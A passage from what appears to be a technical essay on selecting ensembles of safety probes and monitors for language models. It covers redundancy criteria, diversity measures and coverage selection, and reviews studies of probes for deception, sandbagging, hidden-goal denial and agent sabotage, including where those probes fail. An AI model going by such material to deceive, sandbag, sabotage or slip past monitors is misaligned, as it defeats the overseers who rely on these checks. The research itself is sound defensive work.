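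The gap between the classes on this score is 2² + 1.8² = 7.24. If A and B were independent, the variance within each class would also be 7.24, which would put the classes √7.24 = 2.69 standard deviations apart and give an AUROC of 0.971. But A and B have a within-class correlation of 0.9, which adds 2 × 2 × 1.8 × 0.9 = 6.48 to the variance and brings it to 13.72. The classes are therefore only 7.24/√13.72 = 1.95 standard deviations apart, and the AUROC is 0.917. A alone has an AUROC of 0.921, so adding B makes the system slightly worse even though B is a good detector.

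The independence assumption distorts the threshold more than the ranking. A developer who used it to set a threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 4.6% of safe cases, because the rule counts the noise that A and B share as two separate warnings.

A formula by Tumer and Ghosh covers the more general case of averaging. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, give it as

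added error of the average = added error of one classifier × (1 + *δ*(*L* − 1))/*L*,

where *L* is the number of classifiers, all equally good, *δ* is the correlation between them, and "added" error is the part above the unavoidable minimum. Ten uncorrelated classifiers cut the added error to a tenth. With a correlation of 0.9, ten classifiers still leave 91% of it. The factor is the inverse of the effective number of judges that Hossain and colleagues calculate.

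### Minimum redundancy, maximum relevance

Peng, Long and Ding (2005), in *Feature selection based on mutual information criteria of max-dependency, max-relevance, and min-redundancy*, set out the best-known rule of this kind, mRMR. It uses mutual information, *I*(*X*;*Y*), which is the amount by which knowing *X* reduces the uncertainty about *Y*. The developer starts with the detector that has the most information about the label *Y*. In each later round, with *S* the set chosen so far, the developer adds the candidate *X* with the highest value of

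*I*(*X*;*Y*) − (1/|*S*|) Σⱼ *I*(*X*;*X*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over the detectors *X*ⱼ in *S*. The first term is relevance and the second is the average overlap.

Brown and colleagues explain where this rule comes from and what it leaves out. They start from the conditional mutual information *I*(*X*;*Y*|*S*), the exact measure of what a candidate adds. Consider all the information that *X* gives about the label and the set together. Counting the set first, the total is *I*(*X*;*S*) + *I*(*X*;*Y*|*S*). Counting the label first, it is *I*(*X*;*Y*) + *I*(*X*;*S*|*Y*). The two totals must be equal, so

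*I*(*X*;*Y*|*S*) = *I*(*X*;*Y*) − *I*(*X*;*S*) + *I*(*X*;*S*|*Y*).

This says that a candidate's value is its relevance, minus its overlap with the set, plus its overlap with the set given the label. Nothing is approximate yet, but the last two terms still involve the whole set and are as hard to estimate as the quantity on the left. To break them into pairs, Brown and colleagues assume that once *X*'s score is known, the scores of the chosen detectors are independent of one another, both overall and within each class. After dropping parts that are the same for every candidate, they arrive at a general form:

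*J*(*X*) = *I*(*X*;*Y*) − *β* Σⱼ *I*(*X*;*X*ⱼ) + *γ* Σⱼ *I*(*X*;*X*ⱼ|*Y*).

The assumption leads to *β* = *γ* = 1. Ranking the detectors individually corresponds to *β* = *γ* = 0, and mRMR to *β* = 1/|*S*| and *γ* = 0. The assumption is hard to believe for probes on a single model, because it requires two chosen probes to share nothing except what they also share with the candidate.

Peng and colleagues presented mRMR as an "equivalent form" of maximising the full dependency on the label when features are added one at a time. Brown and colleagues reject this because mRMR sets *γ* to zero. That is correct only if every pair of detectors is independent within each class, meaning that no two share any noise.

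The choice of *β* matters a great deal. An older rule, MIFS, adds up the overlaps instead of averaging them. The sum grows with the size of the set while relevance stays on the same scale, so after a few rounds the rule selects almost entirely for low overlap. On GISETTE its test error was 42%, against 2.9% for mRMR, and more than half of the features it chose were decoys. The same could happen with safety detectors, because a broken detector that returns random numbers overlaps with no other detector, and a rule that weights diversity too heavily will pick it.

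### What the missing term was worth

The four probes show what mRMR loses by leaving out overlap given the label. Suppose safe and unsafe cases are equally common and the developer has already chosen A. The terms, in bits, are as follows.

| Probe | Relevance | Overlap with A | Overlap with A given the label | Relevance minus overlap | All three terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.42 | 1.62 | 1.20 | −1.20 | 0 |
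| C | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| D | 0 | 0.26 | 0.49 | −0.26 | 0.23 |

For normally distributed scores, overlap given the label is −½ log₂(1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ* is the within-class correlation. Probe D, which measures only noise, overlaps with A by 0.23 bits more within each class than across all cases, because the difference between the classes partly hides the noise that the two probes share. This excess equals the information that D adds, because a fitted rule can use D to subtract the noise from A. Without the third term, the score would only penalise D for its overlap with A. Brown and colleagues state the general principle that correlated features can be useful if they are more strongly correlated within classes than overall.

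The third term also corrects the score for B. Relevance minus overlap is −1.20, which would mean that adding B destroys information, but the true value is zero. The developer therefore can't use an mRMR score to decide when to stop adding detectors, and must choose the size of the set another way, such as by using the budget or checking joint accuracy.

The loss was large on MADELON, an artificial dataset designed so that features must be judged jointly. Selecting features with mRMR gave a test error of 35.8%, and 82% of the features chosen were decoys. Ranking features individually gave an error of 10.8%. Joint mutual information, which averages overlap as mRMR does but keeps the third term (*β* = *γ* = 1/|*S*|), gave 9.5%.

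On ordinary data the third term mattered much less. Brown and colleagues compared nine rules on 15 standard datasets, and joint mutual information had the best average rank for accuracy, with mRMR second. They conclude that balancing relevance and overlap is extremely important, but that including the third term often isn't. A pool of safety probes could be more like MADELON or more like the 15 datasets, depending on how many of its probes behave like D. No published study seems to have counted them. Probes that respond to things like emotional language are easy to train, so a developer could deliberately add some.

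Keeping the third term also means that the developer needs unsafe cases to estimate overlap within the unsafe class. A developer who assumes that the detectors' noise is correlated in the same way in both classes can instead estimate this overlap from ordinary traffic, since nearly all of it is safe. But under that assumption the developer can also estimate the whole covariance matrix Σ from traffic, use the labelled cases only for the gaps *δ*, and compute the jointly best weights Σ⁻¹*δ*. Unlabelled data therefore helps joint selection as well, so being able to use it is a weaker reason to choose a penalty than it first appears.

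### Three rules, three choices

Mutual information is awkward to estimate for continuous scores, so a developer may prefer correlations. The notes to the mRMR code in MathWorks' *minimum-redundancy maximum-relevance feature selection* mention this as an easy variation. With equal class sizes, a probe's correlation with the label is (*d*/2)/√(1 + *d*²/4), which is 0.707 for A. The table gives the scores of the other three once A is in the set, first with overlap measured within each class and then over all cases.

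| Probe | Correlation with label | Within-class correlation with A | Score | Correlation with A over all cases | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.669 | 0.900 | −0.231 | 0.946 | −0.277 |
| C | 0.447 | 0 | 0.447 | 0.316 | 0.131 |
| D | 0 | 0.700 | −0.700 | 0.495 | −0.495 |

Ranking the probes individually selects B as A's partner, mRMR selects C, and joint prediction selects D. Pairing A with D gave the highest AUROC when the developer fitted the weights.

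Picking B is right only if A's and B's errors are independent. The developer would then get the AUROC of 0.971 calculated by assuming independence.

C is the best detector to add to A when the developer cannot fit weights jointly. Under the independence rule, A and C reach 0.943, A and B reach 0.917, and adding D leaves A's 0.921 unchanged because D gets a weight of zero. Under a plain average, A and C reach 0.933, A and B reach 0.916, and A and D reach only 0.778. A fixed rule cannot subtract D, so D's overlap with A is a fault under such a rule, and mRMR's penalty is correct.

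Picking D assumes that the developer can fit the weights and that the correlation of 0.7 between A and D will persist. If the correlation disappears, the fitted score A − 0.7 × D has an AUROC of 0.877, well below that of A alone. The pair does worse than A alone whenever the correlation drops below 0.35. C is safer. If A and C, previously uncorrelated, develop a correlation of 0.3, the weights fitted earlier still give an AUROC of 0.922, about the same as A alone. A penalty favours detectors that depend less on a relationship that could change, which is probably the best reason to use one even when there is enough data for joint fitting.

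### Determinantal selection

mRMR looks at one candidate at a time and averages its overlaps with the others. Determinantal selection instead gives a single score to a whole set. It comes from determinantal point processes, probability distributions over subsets that physicists first used for fermions, particles that cannot share a state. *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (2012) separates the underlying matrix into quality and similarity, so that

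*L*ᵢⱼ = *q*ᵢ *s*ᵢⱼ *q*ⱼ,

where *q*ᵢ is the quality of item *i* and *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of items *i* and *j*. For detectors, *q* could be the correlation with the label and *s* the correlation between scores. The probability of a set is proportional to the determinant of the part of *L* that belongs to it, and the developer looks for the set of the required size with the largest determinant, a problem that *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity* (2017) treats for recommendation systems.

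The determinant is the product of all the squared qualities and the determinant of the similarity matrix. The second factor is 1 when the detectors are uncorrelated and 0 when any detector is a linear combination of the others. Adding a candidate *X* multiplies the total by

*q*ₓ² × (1 − *R*²),

where *R*² is the share of the variation in *X*'s scores that the chosen detectors explain together. After A, using within-class correlations, this factor is 0.448 × 0.19 = 0.085 for B, 0.2 for C and 0 for D, so the choice is C, as with mRMR.

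The two rules can differ in larger sets because *R*² captures repetition spread over several detectors. For example, if a third detector's score is the sum of two uncorrelated detectors' scores, its correlation with each of them is 0.71. mRMR therefore penalises it by 0.71, less than the 0.9 penalty on B for repeating A, even though the third detector adds no new information. Its *R*² is 1, so the determinant drops to zero and the developer would never include it.

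Finding the best set exactly is impractical for a large pool because the problem is NP-hard. *Faster Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Processes* (2017) describes it as a special case of submodular maximisation and selects greedily on the logarithm of the determinant. The gain from adding a given detector diminishes as the set grows, since *R*² can only rise. But the 63% guarantee also requires a measure that never falls, and the log determinant falls whenever the factor above is less than 1. Like mRMR, the method gives D no credit, because it penalises all shared variation, including noise that a fitted rule could cancel.

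### What counts as overlap

The result of any of these rules depends on which cases the developer uses to measure overlap. Correlating scores over all the cases in a labelled test set, the most obvious choice, counts true signal as repetition. A and C share no noise, yet their correlation over all cases is 0.316 because both tend to score higher on unsafe cases. This figure is the product of their correlations with the label, 0.707 × 0.447. Two perfect detectors that gave every unsafe case a 1 and every safe case a 0 would have a correlation of 1, so each would look completely redundant.

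The size of this effect depends on how common unsafe cases are. In a test set where half the cases are unsafe, it reduces C's score from 0.447 to 0.131. In traffic with one unsafe request in 10,000, the correlation between A and C would be about 0.0002. Unlabelled traffic is therefore better than a balanced test set for measuring redundancy, but it measures within-class correlation among safe cases.

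Measuring correlation within each class removes the shared signal, but the developer still has to choose which class to use. Correlation among safe cases affects false alarms, while correlation among unsafe cases affects how often the detectors miss the same attack. The invented probes have the same correlation in both classes, but real ones need not. Two probes might agree on harmless traffic because both respond to long messages, yet catch different attacks. Two others might look unrelated on harmless traffic, yet both miss every attack in a foreign language. A developer who penalises overlap on ordinary traffic would reject the first pair and accept the second. Under the "any fires" rule, agreement on safe cases is an advantage, so penalising it works against the developer's aim.

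The third option is to measure overlap in errors. The developer sets a threshold for each detector, marks every decision as right or wrong, and compares the mistakes. Kuncheva and Whitaker describe several such measures, including the correlation between the two lists of right and wrong decisions, and the double fault, which is the share of cases that both classifiers get wrong. For a pair of safety detectors, the double fault among unsafe cases is the rate of joint misses, which is what the developer most wants to know. It shouldn't be computed over all traffic, because it could then reflect almost only shared false alarms. If one request in 10,000 is unsafe, joint misses can't exceed 0.01% of cases, while two detectors that each flag 1% of safe requests can share false alarms on up to 1%.

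Measuring errors on unsafe cases requires labels, so it gives up the main practical advantage of a penalty.

### Orthogonal probes can have correlated scores

Some researchers look for variety in the probes' weights instead of their scores. Two linear probes are orthogonal if their weight vectors are at right angles, so that *w*₁·*w*₂ = 0. It is tempting to conclude that they measure unrelated things. But the covariance of their scores is

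*w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₂,

where Σ is now the covariance matrix of the activations. Orthogonal weights guarantee uncorrelated scores only if the activations vary equally in every direction, with no correlations between them.

Suppose an activation vector has two numbers, which are uncorrelated and have variances of 9 and 1. One probe adds the two numbers and the other subtracts the second from the first. Their weights, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are orthogonal, but their scores have a correlation of 0.8, because the covariance is 9 − 1 = 8 and each score has a variance of 10. Both scores depend mostly on the first number, which varies much more than the second. Conversely, probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −9) are far from orthogonal, but their scores are uncorrelated, because the covariance is 9 − 9 = 0.

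This matters for interpreting the nearly 100 deception directions that Boxo and colleagues found by removing one direction after another from the activations. They had Qwen and DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters argue for the right or the wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. They found each direction by training a logistic regression on the last token's activations to distinguish the two kinds of argument. Accuracy collapsed quickly in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, but some signal remained in the larger ones after dozens of rounds of removal.

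Removing the earlier directions makes each new one orthogonal to them, but the probes' scores can still be correlated. Boxo and colleagues report the accuracy of each round, not these correlations. Their experiment shows that information about deception is spread too widely through the activations to be removed with one direction, but not that a developer could build a hundred probes that each add something. Accuracy also declines towards chance in later rounds, and all the probes depend on the same prompted arguments, which the researchers concede may not capture true deception.

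A developer who wants uncorrelated scores can require *w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₂ = 0 instead of *w*₁·*w*₂ = 0 when training the second probe. An even simpler option is to run the finished probes on a sample of traffic and check the correlations between their scores.

### Does diversity predict accuracy?

All of these methods assume that, other things being equal, a more diverse set is more accurate. Kuncheva and Whitaker tested this with ten measures of diversity, all based on which cases each classifier gets right or wrong. Most of their results concern the majority vote of the classifiers.

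The first test used artificial classifiers in teams of three, five or nine, each about 60% or 70% accurate. Within each team, every pair of classifiers was about equally dependent. The rank correlation between each diversity measure and the team's improvement over its best member was at least 0.93.

They then removed the requirement of equal dependence and listed all 563 possible teams of three classifiers that each get exactly 18 of 30 cases right. For nine of the ten measures, the rank correlation with majority-vote accuracy fell to about 0.5. One team had a slightly negative average correlation, which counts as very good on most of the measures, but its majority vote was right on only 17 cases, one fewer than each member alone. An average over pairs does not show how the errors are arranged. In this team, exactly two classifiers were wrong on 13 of the cases, so they outvoted the one that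 was right.

The third test used real data on breast tumours. Kuncheva and Whitaker divided ten measurements into three groups in every possible way and trained one classifier on each group, producing 14,700 teams. The rank correlations between diversity and the improvement from majority voting were between 0.17 and 0.38, which they considered too low to be useful for prediction. They note that the improvements were small, which makes them hard to predict. The last test used teams of nine classifiers on two other datasets, and the average correlations between diversity and accuracy were between 0.08 and 0.30. Among teams whose members were equally accurate on average, the more diverse ones were not visibly more accurate.

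The double fault was a partial exception, and its correlation with the accuracy of the vote reached 0.95 in one setting. Shipp and Kuncheva compared ten measures with ten ways of combining classifiers, and likewise found a reasonable link only for the double fault and one other measure, and only with two of the combining methods. Neither result is strong evidence for the value of diversity itself, because the double fault partly measures accuracy. A team of accurate classifiers has few double faults simply because its members make few mistakes.

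Kuncheva and Whitaker still think there is good reason to want diverse classifiers, but that nobody has yet found how to measure diversity in a way that helps to build a better team. Their evidence has limits for safety detectors, because a majority vote gives every classifier equal weight and counts false alarms and misses alike, whereas a safety system can weight its detectors and has to keep false alarms very low. But the real-data tests are relevant to the developer, because in both cases the differences between plausible sets are small, and the diversity measures did worst at detecting small differences.

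More recent evidence gives somewhat more support to using diversity as a second step. In a 2026 experiment with ensembles of language-model monitors, choosing members for diversity beat choosing them at random once the researchers had removed the weakest monitors. Removing weak monitors first prevents MIFS's failure on GISETTE, where the rule chose decoys because they resembled nothing else. However, random choice is a weak baseline, and a developer with enough labelled cases to identify the weakest detectors may also have enough to compare sets of the remaining detectors directly.

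## One detector for each kind of behaviour, or one trained on all of them

Joint prediction and redundancy penalties both treat "unsafe" as a single label. A developer who puts deception, sabotage and harmful requests under that label could choose a set of detectors that catches nearly every harmful request and no sabotage, because a rare behaviour hardly affects the average. In the third approach, the developer prevents this by listing the behaviours that matter most, training a detector for each, and keeping them all.

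A developer can also train a single detector on as many kinds of bad behaviour as possible. This removes most of the selection problem, because there is no pool of overlapping detectors to choose from, but it works only if what the detector learns carries over to behaviours missing from its training data. Using one detector for each behaviour works only if the list of behaviours is fairly complete and detectors for differently named behaviours respond to different things.

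### Matching probes to kinds of deception

The main evidence for matching comes from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, by Vikram Natarajan and colleagues at LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute. They used instruction-pair probes, which Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. To train one, a researcher enters a plain factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale, as the model's reply twice, once after a system prompt instructing the model to be honest and once after one instructing it to be deceptive. Because the reply is the same, a logistic regression can only tell the two sets of activations apart by the effect of the instruction. Natarajan and colleagues also left out the last five tokens of each reply so that the probe could not rely on whether the statement turned out to be true.

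All 2,000 of their probes on Gemma 2 9B were of this kind. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance, while the layer explained 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. These shares depend on the range of options tried, which included only three layers.

Natarajan and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 16 instruction pairs for particular kinds of deception from a 1991 taxonomy, including white lies, bluffing and forgery. It also wrote seven control pairs for things like jokes and role-play, and 34 pairs that reworded the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty. They tested the probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest responses.

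| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Baseline, with the original instruction pair | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on 150 separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best taxonomy probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The last figure is an upper bound, because the researchers picked each winning probe on the same cases they used to score it, which rewards luck. If 16 unrelated probes all had a true AUROC of 0.70, sampling error alone would raise the best score to about 0.83 on average on the smallest dataset, which has 27 deceptive and 27 honest responses. The real probes are far from unrelated, so luck adds less than that, but it still adds something. A deployed system also has no dataset label on each new case to indicate which probe to use.

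The gain from matching varied widely between datasets. On one in which the model tries to convince a user of something false, the best taxonomy probe raised the AUROC only from 0.984 to 0.985. The largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697, came on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about things they know. The baseline did worse than chance there, tending to score lies below honest answers. Most of the gain came from correcting this, since reversing the baseline's scores would alone have given an AUROC of 0.626.

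In one example, a model playing a spokesperson whose job is to protect Boeing's reputation truthfully answered a question about the 737 MAX. The baseline probe flagged this answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the baseline flags honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

When the researchers in the same study trained a probe on 80% of a dataset and tested it on the rest, it reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. A developer with real examples of a threat can apparently do far better than one who only describes the threat in a prompt. But a probe trained this way can also exploit quirks of its dataset unrelated to deception, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would work in new situations.

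### Picking the right probe in advance

The ceiling of 0.797 is useful only if a developer can tell beforehand which probe will perform best. Natarajan and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first built a synthetic dataset for each of the 16 kinds of deception by prompting the model either to practise that kind or not to, in different wording from the training prompts. The matched probe ranked in the top three for its own kind in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about three expected from random ranking. It beat the baseline in 12 of 16.

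This is evidence that matching works, but the test was easy. Both the training and test data came from telling a model to deceive in a named way, and a model that deceives without being told to might look different. Some of the best scores also had little to do with matching. The evasion probe reached 0.999 on evasion and the hoax probe 0.993 on hoaxes, but the researchers concede that many other probes also did well on those datasets. They take this as a sign that the probes partly measure a general intent to deceive.

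The second test used the original ten datasets. The researchers split each one in half at random, picked the best taxonomy probe on the first half, and checked its rank on the second, repeating this ten times. The chosen probe ranked first on the second half 45% of the time, against 6.25% by chance, and in the top three 67% of the time. The average rank correlation between the two halves was 0.69.

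Stability was lowest on MASK questions where the model has to double down on an earlier lie, which is where a developer would most need it. The rank correlation there was only 0.20, compared with 0.99 on a dataset where the model is told outright to deceive and the same probe won every time. Picking a different winner may not matter much if several probes are about equally good, but the study gives ranks here, not the AUROC that the chosen probe reached on the second half. That AUROC would be a fairer estimate of what matching can achieve than 0.797.

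The choice may not transfer between models either. Natarajan and colleagues cite AUROCs above 0.96 for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' original probe on tests that included sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), but with the same prompts on Gemma 2 9B, they measured an AUROC of 0.518 on sandbagging. They ran the taxonomy probes only on Gemma, so a developer using another model would have to repeat the whole comparison.

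### Different names, similar scores

Natarajan and colleagues checked whether having a probe for each of 16 threats gives 16 different kinds of protection. They correlated the scores of every pair of probes over all the test cases and grouped the probes whose scores rose and fell together.

| Group | Correlations within the group |
|---|---|
| Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie | 0.84–0.97 |
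| Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth, pressure dishonesty | 0.52–0.90 |
| Backstab, hoax, pretense | 0.58–0.74 |
| Counterfeit | – |
| Seven controls | 0.47–0.84 |

So the 16 probes produced roughly four different signals, and the grouping doesn't follow the meanings of their names. The forgery prompt tells the model to fabricate details or evidence, and the counterfeit prompt gives nearly the same instruction, to make up sources or evidence. Yet the forgery probe is grouped with white lies, while the counterfeit probe is in a group of its own. A developer removing duplicates by name would probably drop the counterfeit probe and keep both forgery and white lies.

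The correlations somewhat overstate the redundancy. They cover deceptive and honest cases together, so signal that the probes share counts as redundancy, and they pool ten datasets, so anything that raises both probes' scores on one dataset also raises the correlation. The seven controls correlate with one another at 0.47 or more even though jokes and privacy have little in common, which suggests that some of the correlation comes from training every probe on the same facts at the same layer. A correlation of 0.97 therefore doesn't prove that one of the probes is useless, but the developer still has to check the scores, because probes with different names may detect the same thing.

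In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad data starts to misbehave more widely. Researchers look for the direction in the model's activations that separates misaligned responses from aligned ones. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that these directions were similar across training sets, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) used the same method on models fine-tuned in a different way, but found directions specific to each domain and no single direction for "evilness". This second result would favour separate detectors, although directions at wide angles to each other can still give correlated scores.

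### Eighteen indicators of misaligned thinking

Detectors can also target something smaller than a whole behaviour. In *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models*, Zhou, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) divided misalignment into 18 "misalignment indicators", which are mental steps that can occur in several behaviours. They used an automated pipeline to generate multi-turn conversations for these indicators, and trained linear probes to detect the indicators in the model's activations.

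Zhou and colleagues tested the probes on a mix of scenarios designed to draw out bad behaviour, established benchmarks and ordinary harmless conversations. Across five misaligned behaviours, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.935 on benchmarks unlike the training data, about as good as a strong language-model judge. The researchers also report few false alarms on harmless conversations. The website Wizwand, a secondary source, lists separate AUROCs for tests closer to the training data, ranging from 0.817 for strategic deception to 0.985 for sandbagging. These figures suggest that an average over behaviours can hide weaker detection of one of them.

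Indicators can help a developer catch unlisted behaviours, because a new kind of sabotage may have no detector of its own but still involve a familiar step. However, harmless conversations can involve the same steps, so a positive result from an indicator is weaker evidence that something is wrong than one from a detector for a complete behaviour.

The abstract gives no rule for combining the 18 scores and no measure of their overlap. The AUROC of 0.935 is therefore evidence that the probes work, but not that a developer needs all 18. If the probes overlap as much as Natarajan and colleagues' deception probes, a few might do nearly as well.

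### Training one probe on many kinds of falsehood

*Telling FIBS* argues for broad training. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at FAR.AI built a dataset called Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), with 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. They trained probes to detect knowing falsehoods, meaning statements the model believes to be false, so they didn't have to settle what counts as deception. In the training data, the evidence against the statement nearly always appears earlier in the transcript or is common knowledge, so the same label works for any competent model.

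About three quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, with a yes-or-no question added at the end, such as whether the assistant answered accurately. The assistant's first reply and its answer to this question can each be honest or deceptive, so each source gives four combinations, and a probe cannot succeed just by detecting that the first reply was a lie. Another 18% include responses that models produced in deception games, under pressure to lie, or after a long conversation in which the assistant behaved disreputably. The rest cover special cases such as false reports about tool use. The researchers balanced true and false answers exactly, limited each family to 8,000 transcripts, and estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

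They trained four probe designs on these data. The simplest averages linear probes from six layers and has about 25,000 weights on the largest Qwen model. The second replaces each linear probe with a small neural network. The third combines all six layers and summarises how their activations vary together across tokens. The fourth, the "axial" probe, is a small transformer with over seven million weights that combines information across both tokens and layers.

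None of this training data is specifically about sabotage. To detect sabotage, the researchers use the added-question method described earlier. After each step of the agent's work, they ask it, for example, whether it did anything that the user had not asked for. If the agent is secretly pursuing another task and answers "No", it is lying, and the probe can detect the lie without having learned anything about sabotage.

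This method produced the AUROCs of about 98% on simulated sabotage. One of the two tests, SHADE-Arena, had 14 scenarios with 50 runs each, and in half of the runs the agent was instructed to complete a hidden side task. The probes were not trained on these scenarios, so the result is strong evidence that broad training can carry over to a new setting. The recall figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers set each threshold on the test cases. They also warn that false alarms may still be a problem in real use.

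But the developer still has to choose a question. On the second test, BashArena, the runs were longer and general questions caused false alarms, so the researchers asked whether the agent had taken actions towards a hidden side task, which is exactly how the test was built. Changing the question changed a probe's AUROC on SHADE-Arena by up to 0.33 on the smallest Qwen model, but by no more than 0.06 on Qwen models with at least nine billion parameters. In effect, each question makes a different detector from the same probe. Broad training still makes selection much easier, because the developer has to choose only a question and a probe design instead of choosing from a hundred probes.

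Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested whether the number of families in the training data explained the results. They trained 640 probes on fixed numbers of transcripts drawn from one to 28 families. With 6,000 transcripts, using more than one family sometimes raised the AUROC, by up to 0.049. With 39,000, going from 14 families to 28 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. The total number of transcripts mattered more. Going from 39,000 to the full training set raised the AUROC for all four designs on all three models tested, usually by less than 0.03.

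This weakens the case for breadth, but perhaps not by much. No family has more than about 7,500 usable training transcripts, so a developer needs many families to get a large training set. And 19 of the 28 families use the same method, adding a question to an existing conversation, so adding families may increase variety less than expected.

The FIBS results don't contradict those of Natarajan and colleagues. Their best single probe, with an AUROC of 0.721, was the best of many narrow probes, each trained on a single instruction pair and about 200 facts. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't train probes specifically for sabotage on the same number of transcripts. Neither experiment shows whether a broad detector beats a well-trained narrow detector on the threat that the narrow one was trained to detect.

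### What the developer has to know in advance

A developer who matches detectors to threats has to know what the threats are and have a prompt or some examples for each. The system misses a behaviour the developer did not anticipate unless a detector for something else happens to fire. Redundancy can help here, because if six probes for different kinds of deception all measure much the same thing, a seventh kind may well set them off too. Detectors that measure separate things waste less computation but would miss more unanticipated behaviours.

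A broad detector doesn't need a complete list of unsafe behaviours, but its definition of what to detect must cover the unlisted ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately exclude statements that are misleading but true, so their probes aren't meant to catch an agent that conceals a problem without saying anything false, unless the follow-up question forces it to lie. A harmful request from a user may not involve the model saying anything false, so a developer would still want another detector for misuse.

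The model also has to represent what it is doing as false. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this on eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The axial probe distinguished false denials from true ones with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five models. It reached 0.81 and 0.83 on two that secretly assumed the user's gender, and only 0.63 on one trained to answer maths questions wrongly in English. The researchers argue that this last model may not believe it has the goal when asked about it, and the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. That may well explain the low score, but a developer relying on the probe would still have missed the false denials.

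Another of the eight models promoted a fictional cloud company to business customers but not to free users. With the threshold set for 2% false alarms, the probe caught 94% of the model's denials of this goal to business customers and flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. A developer who tested the model only as a free user would therefore find nothing.

If a specialist detector, trained on one kind of behaviour, fails, the other detectors still work, but a developer who relies on a single broad detector has nothing else to catch what it misses. This is a good reason to put the broad detector in the pool with the specialists and keep only the specialists that catch something it doesn't.

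### Choosing by coverage

Coverage selection chooses detectors by which unsafe cases each one catches, regardless of their names. *Are Aligned Large Language Models Still Misaligned?* (2026) defines the two quantities involved, though it uses them to evaluate sets of automated checks, not to choose them. Coverage is the share of misaligned outputs that at least one check flags, and the false failure rate is the share of aligned outputs that at least one check flags.

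To choose detectors, the developer adds weights for the threats. Let *vᵢ* be the weight of unsafe test case *i*. The aim is to find the set *S* that

maximises Σ *vᵢ* over the unsafe cases that at least one detector in *S* flags,

while *S* flags at most a share *α* of safe cases. A greedy version works as follows:

1. Give each threat a weight, and divide it equally among the test cases of that threat. Otherwise a threat with more test cases would count for more.
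2. Set a threshold for each detector and record which cases it flags. The same detector can enter the pool several times with different thresholds.
3. For each remaining detector, add up the weights of the unsafe cases that it would catch and the chosen set misses. Count the safe cases that it would newly flag.
4. Leave out any detector that would exceed the false-alarm budget. From the others, add the one that gains the most weight per new false alarm.
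5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no detector both fits the budget and catches something new.

In this invented example, the false-alarm budget is 1%, and the developer gives sabotage a weight of 0.5, deception 0.3 and harmful requests 0.2.

| Detector | Deception caught | Sabotage caught | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Weight caught alone | Weight added to the broad detector | False alarms added |
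|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 60% | 40% | 10% | 0.4% | 0.40 | – | – |
| Sabotage | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0.3% | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.3% |
| Deception | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 0.225 | 0.06 | 0.2% |
| Harmful requests | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0.2% | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.2% |

The developer adds the broad detector first because it catches the most additional cases per false alarm. The detector for harmful requests is the weakest alone, but the developer adds it second because the broad detector catches few harmful requests. If the specialists' false alarms don't overlap, the sabotage detector goes in third and brings the total false-alarm rate to 0.9%. The deception detector would raise that rate to 1.1%, so the developer leaves it out, even though it catches more deception than any other detector. The final set catches 60% of deception, 60% of sabotage and 85% of harmful requests.

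If the developer swaps the weights of deception and sabotage, the deception detector replaces the sabotage detector. The right weights depend on how much damage each behaviour would do and how often it is likely to happen, so the developer can't determine them from the test data. A developer should therefore try several sets of weights before discarding a detector.

A case that the set already catches isn't counted again, so the number of new cases a detector adds can only shrink as the set grows. The 63% guarantee for greedy selection therefore applies if the only limit is the number of detectors. It doesn't apply when detectors are picked by gain per false alarm under a false-alarm budget. Suppose the budget is 1%, and one detector catches 2% of unsafe cases with 0.01% false alarms while another catches 90% with 1%. Greedy selection picks the first detector first because it catches more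 cases per false alarm. If the two detectors' false alarms don't overlap, the second no longer fits the budget. The developer should at least compare the final set with the best single detector that fits the budget.

Coverage selection also assumes the "any fires" rule, so it ignores the benefit of a detector that only corrects another's score, or of two detectors that each give the same case a slightly raised score. A developer who plans to fit weights should instead judge the set by its combined score, still separately for each threat.

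An unlisted behaviour has no test cases, so being able to catch it doesn't improve a detector's score. The developer can estimate how much this matters by leaving out one listed threat at a time. For sabotage, the developer would remove every sabotage case and every detector trained on sabotage, choose a set from the remaining detectors, and count how many of the removed cases the set catches. A broad detector that catches most of the omitted behaviour each time is worth including, even if the specialists beat it on the listed threats.

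## Ruling out probes that read something other than the behaviour

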